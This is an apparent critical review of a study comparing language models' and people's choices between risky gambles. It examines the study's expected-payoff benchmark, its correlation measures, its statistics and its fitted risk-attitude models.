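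The models fell into two clusters. Among the leading companies' models, those trained to reason made choices that correlated with the benchmark at 0.86 to 1 and hardly depended on the order of the options. Conversational models made choices that correlated with it at less than 0.5 and depended strongly on the order, on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, and on the kind of explanation requested. Neither group chose much like people, and the highest correlation between any of these models and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku.

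The study meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Every model answered the same questions in both orders, with the same number of samples and the same temperature. Ge and colleagues also tried three wordings of the introduction on eight of the models, and the gap between the clusters remained. The people and models were less closely matched, because each person answered only six questions and the researchers didn't ask people for every kind of explanation.

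The benchmark, however, treats any attitude to risk as an error. Consider an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the payoff.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs (A, B) | Expected utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00, 32.64 | 3.30, 3.33 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000, 3,500 | 56.6, 59.2 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.26, 0.40 |

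The benchmark picks A, A and B, while this agent picks B every time. It disagrees with the benchmark on two of the three pairs without violating any axiom, as P would. A high correlation therefore shows that a model follows expected payoffs, but a model with a low correlation may still maximise expected utility.

The measure of sensitivity to gains and losses has the same limitation. An agent gets a perfect score only if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. A cautious agent might prefer a certain gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of gaining 5,000, and also a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. An expected-utility maximiser could make both choices, but they count as inconsistent. The results on option order are better evidence against the conversational models, because swapping two options should not change an expected-utility maximiser's choice unless it is indifferent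 between them.

Correlation also doesn't measure how reliably an agent chooses. An agent that picks the benchmark's option 60% of the time on every question has a correlation of 1 with it, because the agent's choice probabilities rise and fall with the benchmark's. Ge and colleagues therefore also report squared errors and a measure of decisiveness. These measures don't account for stakes either. A wrong choice reduces the expected payoff by about 1% in the first pair and 12.5% in each of the others, but all three errors count equally.

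People look much less decisive than the models, but this may partly reflect how the researchers combined people's answers. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, the combined data look like one agent choosing inconsistently, even though each person is consistent. The correlation between people's choices and the benchmark was only 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having selected gambles on which people depart most from the benchmark. The study doesn't show that people are generally less rational than reasoning models.

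The statistical evidence for the two clusters is strong for these questions, with p-values below 0.001. But the researchers calculated the p-values by simulating new answers to the same 324 questions, which all come from three pairs of gambles. The intervals therefore don't account for how results might differ with other gambles. The 20 models also aren't 20 independent cases, because six are intermediate versions from the training of one family, Olmo 3.

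Training is a more likely explanation for the difference between the clusters than size or manufacturer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs to the conversational cluster, while the version trained for mathematics belongs to the reasoning cluster, and other pairs of related open models show the same pattern. But the two versions of Qwen may also differ in ways other than training.

Ge and colleagues also fitted models of risk attitudes to the choices, but these models are a poor basis for comparing agents. Two versions fitted people's choices equally well, with a mean squared error of 0.004, but gave very different estimates of the curvature of their utility, where 1 means no aversion to risk. One estimate was 0.87, close to the figures for most of the language models. The other was 0.04, which would make people extremely cautious.
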